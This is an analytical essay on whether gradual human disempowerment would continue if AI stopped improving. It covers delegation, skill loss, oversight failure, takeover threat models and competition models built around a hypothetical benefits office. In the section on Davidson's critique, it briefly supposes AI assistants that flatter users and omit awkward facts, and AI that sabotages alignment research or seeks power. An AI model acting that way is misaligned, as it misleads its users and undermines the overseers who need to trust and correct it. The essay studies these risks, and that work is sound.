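# Gradual disempowerment if AI stops improving: delegation, skill loss and human oversight in institutions

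## What a capability plateau is and what human oversight means

Gradual disempowerment is a slow loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture, without an abrupt AI takeover. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that markets and governments serve people largely because they depend on people's work and thought, and that AI could end that dependence. In the paper's scenario, AI keeps improving, if only in small steps. If AI stopped improving, would the loss of human control stop too?

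A capability plateau is a lasting halt in improvements to what the best AI systems can do. Gradual disempowerment might not stop at a plateau, because people would still choose how many decisions to hand to those systems and how much effort to spend checking them. A ministry, for example, can change both with software it already owns.

### A benefits office

A hypothetical city benefits office decides 50,000 claims for housing support a year. Caseworkers read the files, check income and rent against the rules, phone the claimant when something looks odd, and write decisions that claimants can appeal.

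Then the office buys an AI system. At first, the system shows a recommendation beside each file and the caseworker decides. After a year, the managers see that caseworkers follow the recommendation nearly every time, so they switch to sign-off, in which the system drafts each decision and a caseworker takes about three minutes to approve it. After a budget cut, they drop the sign-off too. Decisions now go straight to claimants, and a small team re-examines a sample of two files in every hundred. The office could make all of these changes without upgrading the software.

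Delegation means letting an AI system make or effectively settle a decision that a person used to make. The system can effectively settle a decision even when a person signs off on it. For example, a caseworker with three minutes per letter and a long queue may add little except a name. Even advice can amount to delegation if nobody ever departs from it.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, includes a risk called "loss of human agency and autonomy". The description covers people delegating key decisions to AI, AI decisions that diminish human control, and the possibility that people may end up feeling disempowered or become "cognitively enfeebled". It combines delegation with its possible effects, but delegation does not always lead to them. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) points out that citizens delegate lawmaking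 to representatives without giving up self-government, so long as they can still understand, criticise and replace them. The equivalent for AI does not require everyone to be an expert, but some people must be able to build the systems and others to interpret them, those affected must be able to challenge the results, and institutions must be able to revise the arrangement. For example, a claimant need not know how the office calculates housing support, as long as she can appeal to somebody who does.

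### What oversight takes

Human oversight means the practical ability of people to understand, challenge, correct and stop an automated decision. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define it more fully as deliberate work by someone assigned and trained to do it. The overseer monitors the system and intervenes when professional judgement, set criteria or the law call for it. Oversight succeeds if it makes harm less likely or less severe. They also warn of badly designed oversight that makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so, which creates only an illusion of control.

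*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) sets out four conditions for effective oversight, which can be applied to the sign-off caseworker. She has causal power if pressing "reject" stops the letter. She has epistemic access if she can tell that a refusal is wrong and how to correct it, which requires the documents, the rules and some time. She has self-control if she is in charge of her own actions, which is presumably harder when she is exhausted after a long queue. She has fitting intentions if she wants to avert the harm, which is less certain if her manager ranks staff by files closed. The office can keep the reject button with almost no effort, but epistemic access takes much more to maintain and can decline without any change to the organisation chart.

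Moving from sign-off to sample checks changes the kind of oversight as well as the amount. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, where somebody can halt or override a single output before it does harm, from systemic oversight, where people monitor aggregate results and retrain or redesign the system. (They add a compliance layer, which enforces legal and contractual duties.) Sign-off is real-time oversight, at least in name. Sample checks are systemic, and they can reveal patterns that no caseworker would notice in their own cases, such as the system wrongly refusing self-employed people. But a claimant whose file falls outside the sample gets no human check before the refusal arrives. Replacing hurried signatures with an audit may still improve oversight, but only if the audit is serious.

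Oversight can fail because of people as well as procedures. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or to miss what it fails to flag, when one's own judgement would have done better. Deskilling is the loss of the ability to do a task unaided after a machine has been doing it. An organisation's fallback capacity is its remaining ability to do the work without AI. If the housing system went down for a month, about 4,000 claims would pile up, and clearing them would depend on how many staff could still decide a claim from scratch. Gaube and colleagues count having people take over when a system fails or reaches its limits as the least demanding form of effective oversight, but an office without fallback capacity cannot do even that. It may also have reached lock-in, where leaving an automated system has become too expensive or legally difficult to be a real option.

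### Capability, price and adoption

AI capability, price and adoption can stop changing at different times, although people often speak of AI "stopping" as one event. The price of using a system can keep falling after capability stops improving, so a small town that could not afford the housing software this year may buy it in five years. Adoption could continue even if both price and capability stood still. The office in the example went from using the software for advice to checking only a sample of its decisions because managers looked at their own records and then at their budget. Adoption could also stop while capability improves. If a court forbade automated refusals, adoption in benefits offices would halt while the models kept improving.

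Diffusion is the spread of an existing technology through organisations, with the changes in work and rules that this requires. Much of it consists of contracts, training and rewritten procedures, all of which could continue during a capability plateau. Any deployment overhang that existed when AI stopped improving would also remain. Deployment overhang is the gap between the autonomy that existing AI systems could handle and the autonomy users give them. For example, an office has a large overhang if it uses AI only for advice when the software is good enough for sign-off.

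A halt would also help the overseers, because the sample team could catalogue a fixed system's typical mistakes. That is difficult when a new version arrives every few months. The advantage is limited, though, because conditions would keep changing. Gaube and colleagues list drift, the change in a model's effectiveness over time, among the problems oversight has to deal with. A system built around the rents of 2026 would gradually become less accurate unless somebody kept updating it.

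### AI in December 2026, and two levels at which it might freeze

The plateau is hypothetical, and none had arrived by December 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the "time horizon" of public models was doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The tasks are largely software tasks.

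A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks a model can complete, using the time they take skilled people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and, for most tasks, averages the times of those who succeed. It then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the human time. The horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%. A model with a 27-hour horizon therefore has an even chance of completing a task that would take a capable person 27 hours, though the model itself usually works much faster.

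The growth rate is more reliable than the number of hours. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's time-horizon analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were systematically wrong, and the 27-hour figure is presumably about as uncertain.

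A different kind of measurement is also hard to read as a slowdown. OpenAI published figures for how well 13 of its models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, predict a body of its own code that it had held back for testing. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the prediction error in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The error fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. These figures cover only one company's code and one narrow skill.

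The effects of a plateau depend on the level at which AI stops improving. A plateau at the level of late 2026 would leave the world with systems of the kind just described, while one at the level of 2025 or earlier would leave much weaker systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time-horizon measure and put the best models of early 2025 at about 50 minutes, with a doubling time of about seven months. METR added GPT-5 to its chart in August 2025, at 2 hours 17 minutes. In January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*), and a model released soon afterwards reached about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The increase from early 2025 to late 2026 is about thirtyfold. This ratio is rough because METR changed its tasks along the way, but no plausible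 correction would make the two levels similar.

Even under the stronger freeze, machines would be far from able to do every job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none, including the two most capable, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. METR gives reasons to expect a result like this. Its tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and it compares models with human newcomers who lack background knowledge of the project. Most jobs involve other people, and no program can score whether the work succeeded. Deciding a housing claim, for example, depends partly on rules and partly on whether the claimant's account of a separation is believable.

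### What evidence from weaker systems can show

Most of the evidence on oversight comes from the weaker level, and some of it comes from automation far older than language models. Gaube and colleagues note that researchers have studied such problems for decades in aviation, nuclear power and industrial production. The age of this evidence is partly an advantage for studying a plateau. If caseworkers approve a mediocre program's mistakes, then this failure does not depend on the program being highly capable, and a freeze at any later level would come too late to prevent it.

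The size of an effect could grow or shrink when systems make fewer errors. According to Gaube and colleagues, error detection depends on how detectable the errors are, whether the overseer is able to identify them, and whether the available interventions work. A better system may leave only errors that are hard to see. It also makes deference more reasonable, because accepting an output counts as automation bias only when the person's own judgement would have been better, and this happens less often as the system improves.

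Take some made-up figures for the sign-off stage. Suppose the system gets 4% of its drafts wrong, or 2,000 a year, and caseworkers catch half, so 1,000 wrong decisions reach claimants. A better system gets only 0.4% wrong, or 200 a year. Caseworkers now meet an error once in 250 files and grow less alert, and suppose they catch only one in ten. Then 180 wrong decisions reach claimants, who are far better off, but caseworkers catch 20 errors a year instead of 1,000. That drop becomes a loss if, for example, a change in the law makes the better system fail on a whole class of claims, because the office then has to rely on people who have almost stopped finding errors.

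### How bad it could get

"Loss of control" covers outcomes of very different severity. The mildest is weaker oversight in one institution. The benefits office makes decisions that its own staff can no longer properly check, and some claimants are harmed as a result. But voters, courts and journalists elsewhere keep their powers and can force the office to fix the problem.

Relative disempowerment is broader, because it includes cases where people may live well but have a shrinking share of influence over what happens. Kulveit and colleagues describe an economy in which labour's share of income falls towards zero and people live comfortably on capital income or state payments, but have less and less say in where resources go. For culture, they draw a comparison with Indigenous peoples in North America, many of whose artists produce remarkable work while their cultures remain marginal within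 modern states. In the benefits example, relative disempowerment could mean that every agency in the country checks only a sample of decisions, payments arrive on time, and no minister or judge can change how the systems apply the rules.

Absolute disempowerment means that people can no longer secure even their basic needs or freedoms. Kulveit and colleagues sketch one route to it, in which AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials until necessities become unaffordable, even though the economy looks rich by standard measures. Even a hundred badly supervised benefits offices would not lead to this without further steps, each of which needs its own evidence.

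A loss of human influence can be severe without being permanent. Kulveit and colleagues treat the disempowerment they fear as both global and permanent, whereas *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates severity from permanence. It uses H<sub>agency</sub>(t) for the influence people have at a given time, on a scale from 0 to 1, and Q<sub>agency</sub> for the probability, given some hazardous process, that people avoid losing that influence permanently. Neither is a calibrated measurement, but the distinction allows for cases where people have little influence now and good prospects of regaining it. On this account, dependence, temporary delegation or an interruption of control is not enough for permanent disempowerment, which requires both a loss of influence and the permanent absence of any realistic way to restore it.

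Absolute disempowerment across a society would be a catastrophe even if it were not permanent. Relative disempowerment is harder to classify, since people in that condition may be healthy and prosperous. Sienicki and Sienicki would call it existential only if it were permanent and extensive enough to curtail humanity's future, and they accept that this involves a value judgement about which kinds of influence matter. One anonymous participant in the expert survey estimated a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome under business as usual and 5% with pragmatic mitigations, citing gradual disempowerment among the reasons. These estimates are hard to use without knowing which outcome the participant had in mind.

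The same distinction applies to individual offices. One office may check its decisions badly today but could restore proper oversight within months because it still has twenty trained caseworkers and a contract it can cancel. Another may run a careful audit while its last experienced caseworkers retire and its paper procedures go out of date. The second office has better oversight today, but if its audit team finds a serious problem, it will have no experienced caseworkers to take over the files.

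## Which parts of the disempowerment argument survive a plateau

The argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* has six steps. Kulveit and colleagues set them out roughly as follows:

1. Economies, governments and cultures mostly produce what people want, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. People keep these systems on course in two ways. They act deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and they also have influence simply because the systems cannot run without human work and thought.
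3. If the systems come to rely less on people, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others. A company can turn money into political influence, and then use the influence to make more money.
6. If all the systems drift far enough, people can no longer command resources or affect outcomes, and may not even be able to keep themselves alive. The paper counts this as an existential catastrophe.

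Much of this list would still apply after a plateau. Companies could still lobby, for instance. But the rest of the argument depends heavily on economies and governments ceasing to rely on people, and a plateau would limit how far that could go.

A government relies on people to work, pay taxes and fight, and it also relies on them to make decisions. Existing AI could take over many of the decisions while people still did most of the work. In the benefits office, software could decide every claim while nurses, electricians and drivers went on paying the taxes that fund the benefits.

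### Wages, taxes and soldiers

Labour has received around 60% of US GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up a fairly stable share of around 70%. People earn money by working and influence what gets produced by spending it. The economic part of Kulveit and colleagues' argument is that AI could break this circuit, because money would no longer flow mainly to workers.

Machines would have to do nearly all paid work to break it completely. The paper illustrates this with a simplified model, inspired by simulations by the economists Korinek and Suh, in which the share of tasks that only people can do falls to zero over a fixed period. Wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. A plateau would stop the share from reaching zero. This might happen while wages are still rising or after they have started to fall, and we can't determine which from a simplified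 model.

If AI stayed at its late-2026 level, people would probably still do a great deal of paid work, as Hong's trial of the best models suggests. Even so, if machines took over work worth a third of the wage bill, the displaced workers found no other work and GDP stayed the same, labour's share of GDP would fall from 60% to 40%. That would be a severe adjustment, but workers could still halt much of the economy by striking, and most households would still have wages to spend.

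The argument about taxes gets stronger as a state draws more of its revenue from AI. States that tax their citizens have a reason to keep them educated and productive. Kulveit and colleagues contrast this with rentier states, which live on oil or similar revenue and have less need to listen to their citizens. A government that drew a fifth of its revenue from the profits of AI companies would have slightly less reason to care about its workers, and one that drew nine tenths would have much less. A plateau would probably keep most countries near the lower end of that range.

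Governments also need people to enforce their orders. Soldiers and police can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a government that mistreats the families its soldiers come from risks a coup. These checks hold until machines can do most of the enforcing, including the physical part. Surveillance requires much less automation, because software that reads messages and flags likely protesters lets a few officers watch a large population. Kulveit and colleagues worry that a state could predict unrest and shut it down before it had any effect. Weaker versions of this seem possible with existing tools.

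### Discretion, paperwork and skill

Official discretion is much easier to lose. Kulveit and colleagues point out that officials use judgement when they apply laws, even laws that are rigid on paper. A caseworker might hold back a refusal for a week because the claimant has just come out of hospital and probably has the missing payslip at home. Once software sends the refusals directly, nobody can do that, however limited the software is.

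Discretion also has drawbacks, since it allows favouritism and prejudice. Kulveit and colleagues themselves think that AI-run administration might bring less petty corruption. In their argument, discretion matters mainly as a check on power, because officials can question or refuse a bad order. A government can avoid that check by choosing software that carries the order out.

Delegation can also make administrative decisions harder to explain. A committee can summon a human official and ask why she refused a claim, but if software refused it, the committee may need more software to make sense of the records. A fixed system would be easier to investigate, but some of the difficulty comes from the number of automated decisions, which an agency can increase without changing the model.

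The argument about legislation also survives a plateau. Kulveit and colleagues describe politicians who ask AI what laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is. Lawyers already use AI to draft contracts and analyse documents, so politicians could do this with current systems. If drafting takes little effort, statutes could become longer and more intricate until citizens, and even legislators, need AI to read them. In the paper's stronger version, machines write law for other machines and people cannot follow it at all. That probably requires better AI or a very long period of neglect.

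Skills can decline before anyone delegates a task to AI. When people expect machines to take over a task, firms stop training staff for it and individuals stop learning it, which makes automation more likely and more necessary. Kulveit and colleagues call this anticipatory disinvestment. Because it depends on expectations, it could continue after AI stopped improving. If everybody knew about the plateau, scarce skills would pay well and people would go back to learning them. But nobody could be sure of a plateau until it had lasted for some time, so students might avoid computer science for years because they wrongly expected AI to take over the work.

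Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions would delegate so much largely because of competition. A firm that keeps strict human review is slower and more expensive than a rival that drops it. The strength of this pressure depends on what review costs and whom the errors harm. In the benefits office, errors mostly harm the claimants who are wrongly refused, so dropping review can look like a saving even when the software is mediocre.

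The argument about culture also survives only in part. Existing AI can produce cheap, personalised entertainment and act as a companion, and it would still do so during a plateau. Kulveit and colleagues think societies need time to develop "antibodies" to new technologies, as they slowly did with spam email and social media addiction. A plateau would give them that time. The paper's most extreme cultural scenario, in which machines make culture mainly for other machines, would need systems that act far more independently than today's.

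| Mechanism | What it requires | At a plateau |
|---|---|---|
| Workers lose their income and spending power | Machines do nearly all paid work | Mostly blocked, though partial losses could be large |
| States stop depending on taxpayers | AI profits replace most taxes on work | Mostly blocked, with weaker versions possible |
| States stop depending on soldiers and police | Machines can use force on a large scale | Mostly blocked, but surveillance can still grow |
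| Officials lose discretion | Delegation of routine decisions | Survives |
| Administration becomes opaque | Delegation in large volumes | Survives, though a fixed system is easier to study |
| AI drafts and interprets the law | Competent legal drafting | Survives, apart from the most extreme version |
| People stop investing in skills | A belief that automation is coming | Survives until people recognise the plateau |
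| Firms drop human review to compete | Review costs the firm more than errors do | Survives |
| AI shapes what people read and watch | Cheap, personalised content | Survives, but people have time to adapt |
| Machines make culture for machines | Largely independent AI systems | Mostly blocked |

### A narrower claim

Kulveit and colleagues' conclusion depends on machines eventually outcompeting people in almost every role, so it does not carry over if AI stops improving before that happens. The table supports a narrower claim, which needs its own defence. Institutions could hand existing systems so many decisions, and let so much skill lapse, that people could no longer correct the results, even though the economy still depended on human work.

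An obvious objection is that workers whom the economy needs can usually make demands. Kulveit and colleagues partly answer this by noting that states have seized property, revoked rights and even committed genocide while they still depended on human workers and soldiers. That dependence left people with some influence, and systems that failed to support basic human needs eventually collapsed. The need for human labour therefore limits how badly things can go, but it still allows very bad outcomes. A plateau would preserve that limit, which makes absolute disempowerment much less likely, at least as a lasting condition, but still allows a great deal of relative disempowerment.

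"What failure looks like" (2019), by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, is one of the older accounts of a slow loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues quote, and part of it also survives a plateau. Christiano warned that machine learning would make people better at getting "what we can measure", and that this could cause a slow catastrophe. That could happen without further progress in AI. A benefits office can count closed files much more easily than it can count people it wrongly refused, so software tuned to close more files may wrongly refuse more people. Christiano also feared that some systems would develop patterns of behaviour that expand their own influence, eventually leading to a sudden breakdown. That risk seems to depend more on capability.

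Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell (2023) described a "production web", in which companies automate internally to move faster and then prefer to deal with other automated companies. Eventually they form a closed loop that needs neither human workers nor human customers, so they have no commercial reason to protect people. If AI plateaued, the loop would not close, because it would still need people to repair machines or buy products.

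Atoosa Kasirzadeh's "accumulative" hypothesis (2024) depends least on AI capability. In her account, AI gradually weakens economic and political structures until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. If hospitals, banks and ministries had all lost their fallback capacity, a long outage might trigger a collapse. But people could presumably rebuild, so it is less clear why the collapse would be irreversible.

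### Davidson's objections

The researcher Tom Davidson criticizes the paper in detail in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he presents as rough notes. He finds the scenario convincing only when it relies on misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its developers or users did not intend) or when it ends with a few people in charge. He accepts that everyone could lose power even if researchers solved technical alignment, but he guesses that this is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

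His economic objection is that if machines did all the work but could not own property, everything they earned would go to their human owners. Even if AI systems earned wages, cheap copying might push those wages down to subsistence level, and governments could tax the wages at more than 50%. People would become very unequal, but humanity as a whole would stay rich.

Kulveit and colleagues anticipate the tax proposal. If citizens live on money that the state collects from AI companies, they depend on the state while the state no longer depends on them, which turns an economic problem into a political one. The paper also cites Beren Millidge (2025), who argues that owning capital is not enough to keep power during rapid technological growth. The English landed aristocracy was in a strong position at the start of the industrial revolution but still lost power to entrepreneurs.

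Davidson's objection is stronger at a plateau. Most people would still earn wages, so less would depend on who owned the machines, and growth would probably be slower than in Millidge's example. But owners could keep their income and still lose control. Davidson remarks that a human owner could stay competitive by letting AI make as much money as possible with no oversight. Such an owner would get richer without knowing what the business was doing. If every large firm were run this way, the result would be close to what the narrower claim describes, even though humans still owned the firms.

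Davidson also doubts that the people at the top would lose power. He says only dozens of people control the leading governments and AI companies. If alignment were solved, they could ask truthful superintelligent assistants whether their current course would end in disaster. Cooperation would also be easier to sustain because they deal with one another repeatedly. Kulveit and colleagues imagine leaders who remain formally in charge but depend on AI for advice, drafting and implementation, until their votes and signatures have little effect on what happens. Davidson replies that this sounds fine if the AI is well aligned.

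If AI plateaus, leaders would have no superintelligent assistants to warn them. They would still need human officials and soldiers, so they could not ignore everybody else. A deal among a few dozen people would also settle less than Davidson suggests, because once a technology is mature and widely available, thousands of agencies and firms decide for themselves how much human review to keep. Changing what they do takes laws and inspectors.

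The part of the critique that changes most concerns misalignment. Davidson thinks the scenario is most distinctive if AI is moderately misaligned: it does not seek power, but it does not faithfully serve people's interests either. He doubts that this condition would last. Millions of superintelligent systems, thinking more than a hundred times faster than people, would spend years working on alignment. If they were aligned enough to make progress, each success would help with the next. If they made none, one possible reason is deliberate sabotage, which would mean that the real problem was power-seeking AI after all. (He allows that the middle state might persist anyway.)

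This argument is much weaker without superintelligent researchers, and moderate flaws could last for a long time. An office assistant that flatters its users and tends to leave out awkward facts would not plot against anyone, but managers might rely on it for decades. However, alignment research could continue after AI stops improving, and human researchers would be working on systems whose capabilities no longer changed. The plateau would also limit how much damage a misaligned system could do on its own initiative.

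Davidson then tries to build the strongest version of the argument he is criticising, and finds it more convincing than he expected. He imagines about twenty leading AI companies spread over several rival blocs, with hundreds of smaller firms adapting their models. Customers reward products that flatter them and give them an edge over other people. Sellers spend less on truthfulness because few customers ask for it, and people adopt beliefs that justify what they are already doing. Much of this could happen with existing products, but he also imagines AI taking up a growing share of the economy for worthless purposes of its own, which would be much harder if AI stopped improving.

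His more basic objection is that handing decisions to AI can be good. People are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and a well-aligned system might carry out their wishes better than they could. He suggests that human decision-making might come to look like a ten-year-old making big decisions. That comparison depends on machines far more capable than today's. At a plateau, people would still be better at many things, and the best arrangement would often combine people and AI. But the objection holds for narrow tasks. If software wrongly refuses far fewer claimants than caseworkers did, claimants have benefited, and a critic of delegation has to show what they lost in exchange.

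Finally, Davidson argues that people can respond to a slow process as it happens. A coup or an AI takeover may leave no time to react, but gradual disempowerment would become easier to understand as it unfolded, and powerful AI could help with the response. He concludes that much of the work can wait.

The case for starting early is that the process might be hard to notice and resist. Kulveit and colleagues expect economic growth to hide the loss of influence. They also note that rules limiting AI reduce its benefits, which gives firms a reason to evade the rules and puts cautious countries at a disadvantage. To make the process visible, they propose tracking measures such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes, how much AI spends without supervision, and the complexity of legislation.

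A plateau would allow more time for repairs. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in "AI as Normal Technology", expect the effects of AI to unfold over decades even if progress continues. But a plateau would also remove the superhuman help that Davidson counts on, so people would have to make the repairs with whatever skills they had kept, and the loss of those skills may be part of the damage. For example, an office that notices the problem ten years after its last experienced caseworker retired would first have to find someone who can train new ones.

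### What permanence would require

Sienicki and Sienicki argue that each step toward permanent disempowerment needs its own argument, from the first transfer of authority to AI to the loss of any realistic way to recover. For example, evidence that officials defer to software has no bearing on whether they could stop. Even a failure to recover by a particular date would not prove permanence without an explanation of why recovery would remain out of reach.

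They also offer a simple way of thinking about control. Let C<sub>AI</sub> stand for the consequential capabilities of AI systems, and C<sub>control</sub> for the combined ability of developers, governments and other institutions to understand, monitor and interrupt what those systems do. The gap between them is

G(t) = C<sub>AI</sub>(t) − C<sub>control</sub>(t).

If capabilities grow faster than control, the gap widens. Suppose instead that C<sub>AI</sub> stays constant. Then

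dG/dt = −dC<sub>control</sub>/dt,

so the gap widens only if control declines, and it does so at the same rate. This is a neat statement of the worry about a plateau, in which the machines stand still and the overseers get worse.

The two quantities have no common unit, and Sienicki and Sienicki treat the gap between them as shorthand. The gap may already be unsafe without widening, or may widen and still leave a comfortable margin. It is also doubtful that C<sub>AI</sub> would stay constant at a plateau. Sienicki and Sienicki note that fairly limited systems can be hard to control if people deploy them widely enough or connect them to important decisions. A model that only drafts letters becomes more consequential once somebody lets it send them, so diffusion could raise C<sub>AI</sub> even without technical progress.

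Lost skill is probably not enough to make disempowerment permanent at a plateau. An office could train new caseworkers within a few years. Rebuilding a whole profession might take a generation, but books, old records and practitioners in other countries would help. Legal barriers do not look permanent either, as long as a working legislature can repeal them.

A ruling group that used AI to suppress all opposition would be a more serious obstacle, because it could deliberately block every route back. This is close to the concentration of power that Davidson fears. But at a plateau, the group would still need people to run the economy and staff the security services, and some of them might eventually refuse. The group could keep power for a very long time, but we would need a further reason to think it would keep it forever.

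The plateau might also end. During a thirty-year plateau, a society might lose most of its capacity for oversight, with consequences that were bad but reversible. If AI then started improving again, the original argument would apply once more, and people would be much less able to respond.

### How the experts rated loss of agency

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* is a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the others' anonymous responses. The 272 participants came from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the following five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once for business as usual and once for a world with pragmatic, cost-effective mitigations. Participants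 rated only the risks they claimed to know about, and 127 claimed expertise in loss of human agency and autonomy.

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts did not rate loss of agency among the five most severe risks, which averaged 3.44 to 3.49 out of 5 under business as usual. With mitigations, they put the probability of a catastrophic outcome from loss of agency at roughly 5% to 10% on average. They put all 24 risks at 5% or more, and only five others above 10%. A related category, "overreliance and unsafe use", came eighth when the experts picked their top three concerns but twentieth for severity.

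Power centralisation ranked higher. The experts gave it an 18% chance of a catastrophic outcome under business as usual (95% interval 12.1% to 24.8%) and 11% with mitigations. This fits Davidson's view that rule by a few people is the more serious danger, but the comparison is loose because the two groups of experts only partly overlapped.

The study also defines "catastrophic" broadly, to include more than a million deaths, financial losses of more than $100 billion, or a global collapse of democracy. A very expensive failure of automated systems could therefore count even if people kept all their influence, and the definition doesn't require the harm to be permanent.

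In their written comments, the experts interpreted loss of agency in very different ways. One feared that society would come to depend on millions of interacting AI agents that nobody could simply turn off. Another gave a 10% probability to "severe" harm, one level below catastrophic, and cited suicides linked to emotional reliance on AI. One held users primarily responsible for acting, while another named the developers of general-purpose AI. Because the experts were in effect answering different questions, the average of their answers is hard to interpret.

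The numbers could be too high because the participants were specialists in AI risk, some of whom had put themselves forward, and they may worry more than other experts do. The study cites research in which domain experts gave much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters did. The numbers could also be too low, because the study's severity scale may suit sudden security disasters better than slow social change, and five years is a short window for a process that might take decades. Neither scenario specified that AI had stopped improving.

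## Models of competition that rewards dropping human review

Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push institutions into delegating to AI. A simple game shows how that pressure can last even if the AI never changes.

### A two-firm game

Suppose two companies use the same AI system to process housing claims for city governments. Each company can have people review every decision or drop the review. The table gives their yearly profits in millions of dollars, with company A's profit first.

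| | B keeps review | B drops review |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps review** | 10, 10 | 6, 13 |
| **A drops review** | 13, 6 | 8, 8 |

These payoffs are fictional, but they represent things a company could measure: reviewers' wages, contracts won or lost on price, and the cost of mistakes. A company that drops review alone saves the wages, charges less and wins contracts, so it earns 13. Its rival still pays reviewers and has fewer contracts, so it earns 6. If both drop review, neither gains contracts from the other, lower prices pass much of the saving to the cities, and both pay for more mistakes, so each earns 8.

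Company A does better by dropping review whatever B does. If B keeps review, A earns 13 instead of 10. If B drops it, A earns 8 instead of 6. B has the same incentives, so both drop review and earn 8 each, although they would earn 10 each if both kept it. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Better AI could change the payoffs, but even if AI stops improving, the dilemma lasts as long as review costs a company more than it brings in.

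A fine for dropping review can remove the dilemma. With a fine of exactly 3, A would be indifferent between keeping and dropping review if B kept it (13 − 3 = 10), and would prefer to keep it if B dropped it (6 for keeping it, 5 for dropping it). Any fine above 3 makes keeping review the better choice whatever B does. The regulator still has to find out whether a company really reviews its decisions, which is hard if a three-minute signature counts as review.

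The companies might also police each other. Suppose they compete every year, and each keeps review until the other drops it, then drops it forever. Let δ be the discount factor, meaning what a dollar of next year's profit is worth today. Keeping review is worth 10/(1 − δ) in total. Dropping it brings in 13 once and 8 in every later year. Keeping it is at least as good if

10/(1 − δ) ≥ 13 + 8δ/(1 − δ),

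which simplifies to δ ≥ 0.6. Most companies value next year's profit at well over 60 cents on the dollar, so cooperation looks easy. But the calculation assumes that each company learns within a year what the other has done. If B took two years to notice, A would earn 13 twice, and the threshold would rise to about 0.77. If B took five years, it would be about 0.90.

### Private savings and shared losses

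*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) analyses a similar conflict over jobs. In its model, N identical firms in one industry each choose what share of their tasks to automate. A task costs w if a worker does it and c if AI does, so automating it saves s = w − c. Each further task is harder to automate, and k measures how quickly the difficulty grows.

Workers are also customers. They spend a fraction λ of their income on the industry's products, and those who lose their jobs recover a fraction η of their lost wages through new work or benefits. Each automated task therefore reduces the industry's sales by

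ℓ = λ(1 − η)w.

The firms split total sales equally, so the firm that automates a task keeps the whole saving but bears only ℓ/N of the lost sales. Its rivals bear the rest. It goes on automating until the next task isn't worth the trouble, which happens at a share of (s − ℓ/N)/k. If the firms chose together to maximise their total profit, they would count all the lost sales and stop at (s − ℓ)/k. As long as both shares lie between 0 and 1, the gap is

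ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k.

In one of the paper's examples, AI costs 30% as much as a worker, workers spend half their income on the industry's products, and those laid off recover 30% of their wages. With the wage and k both set to 1, seven competing firms would each automate 65% of their tasks, though their combined profit would be highest at 35%. Automation would add about a quarter as much to each firm's profit at 65% as at 35%. A monopolist would stop at 35% because all the sales lost to layoffs would be its own. Foreseeing the lower profit wouldn't change what the competing firms do, because each firm's best choice is the same whatever the others do.

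The gap exists at any fixed level of AI. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas show that more productive AI would widen it, because each firm automates more to win customers from the others, but these gains cancel out when all of them do it. *AI-Driven Alpha Decay* (Meng and Chen, 2026) describes a similar race among investment funds, though its evidence comes from simulations. A plateau would remove this cause of widening. If AI only got cheaper, both shares would rise by the same amount, so the gap would not change. However, firms would probably get better at fitting existing AI into their work. If that lowered k from 1 to 0.7, the seven firms would automate 93% of their tasks when 50% would be best, and the gap would grow from 30 to 43 percentage points.

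The gap could also shrink over time as more of the displaced workers find new jobs. It disappears if those workers recover all their lost income, and if they end up earning more than before, firms automate too little. There is no agreement on which outcome is more likely. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026) sets out three views: AI hollows out jobs, reshapes them gradually, or creates new ones.

The size of the effect depends heavily on λ. In few industries do workers spend half their wages on the industry's own products, and if the figure were 5%, the gap between the seven firms' choice and the joint optimum would shrink to 3 points. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that in a real economy, layoffs in one industry reduce spending in all the others, so a model of a single industry understates the problem. That seems right, but it makes the illustrative numbers a poor guide to any particular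 industry. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also acknowledge that AI has not yet displaced enough workers to make the effect easy to detect.

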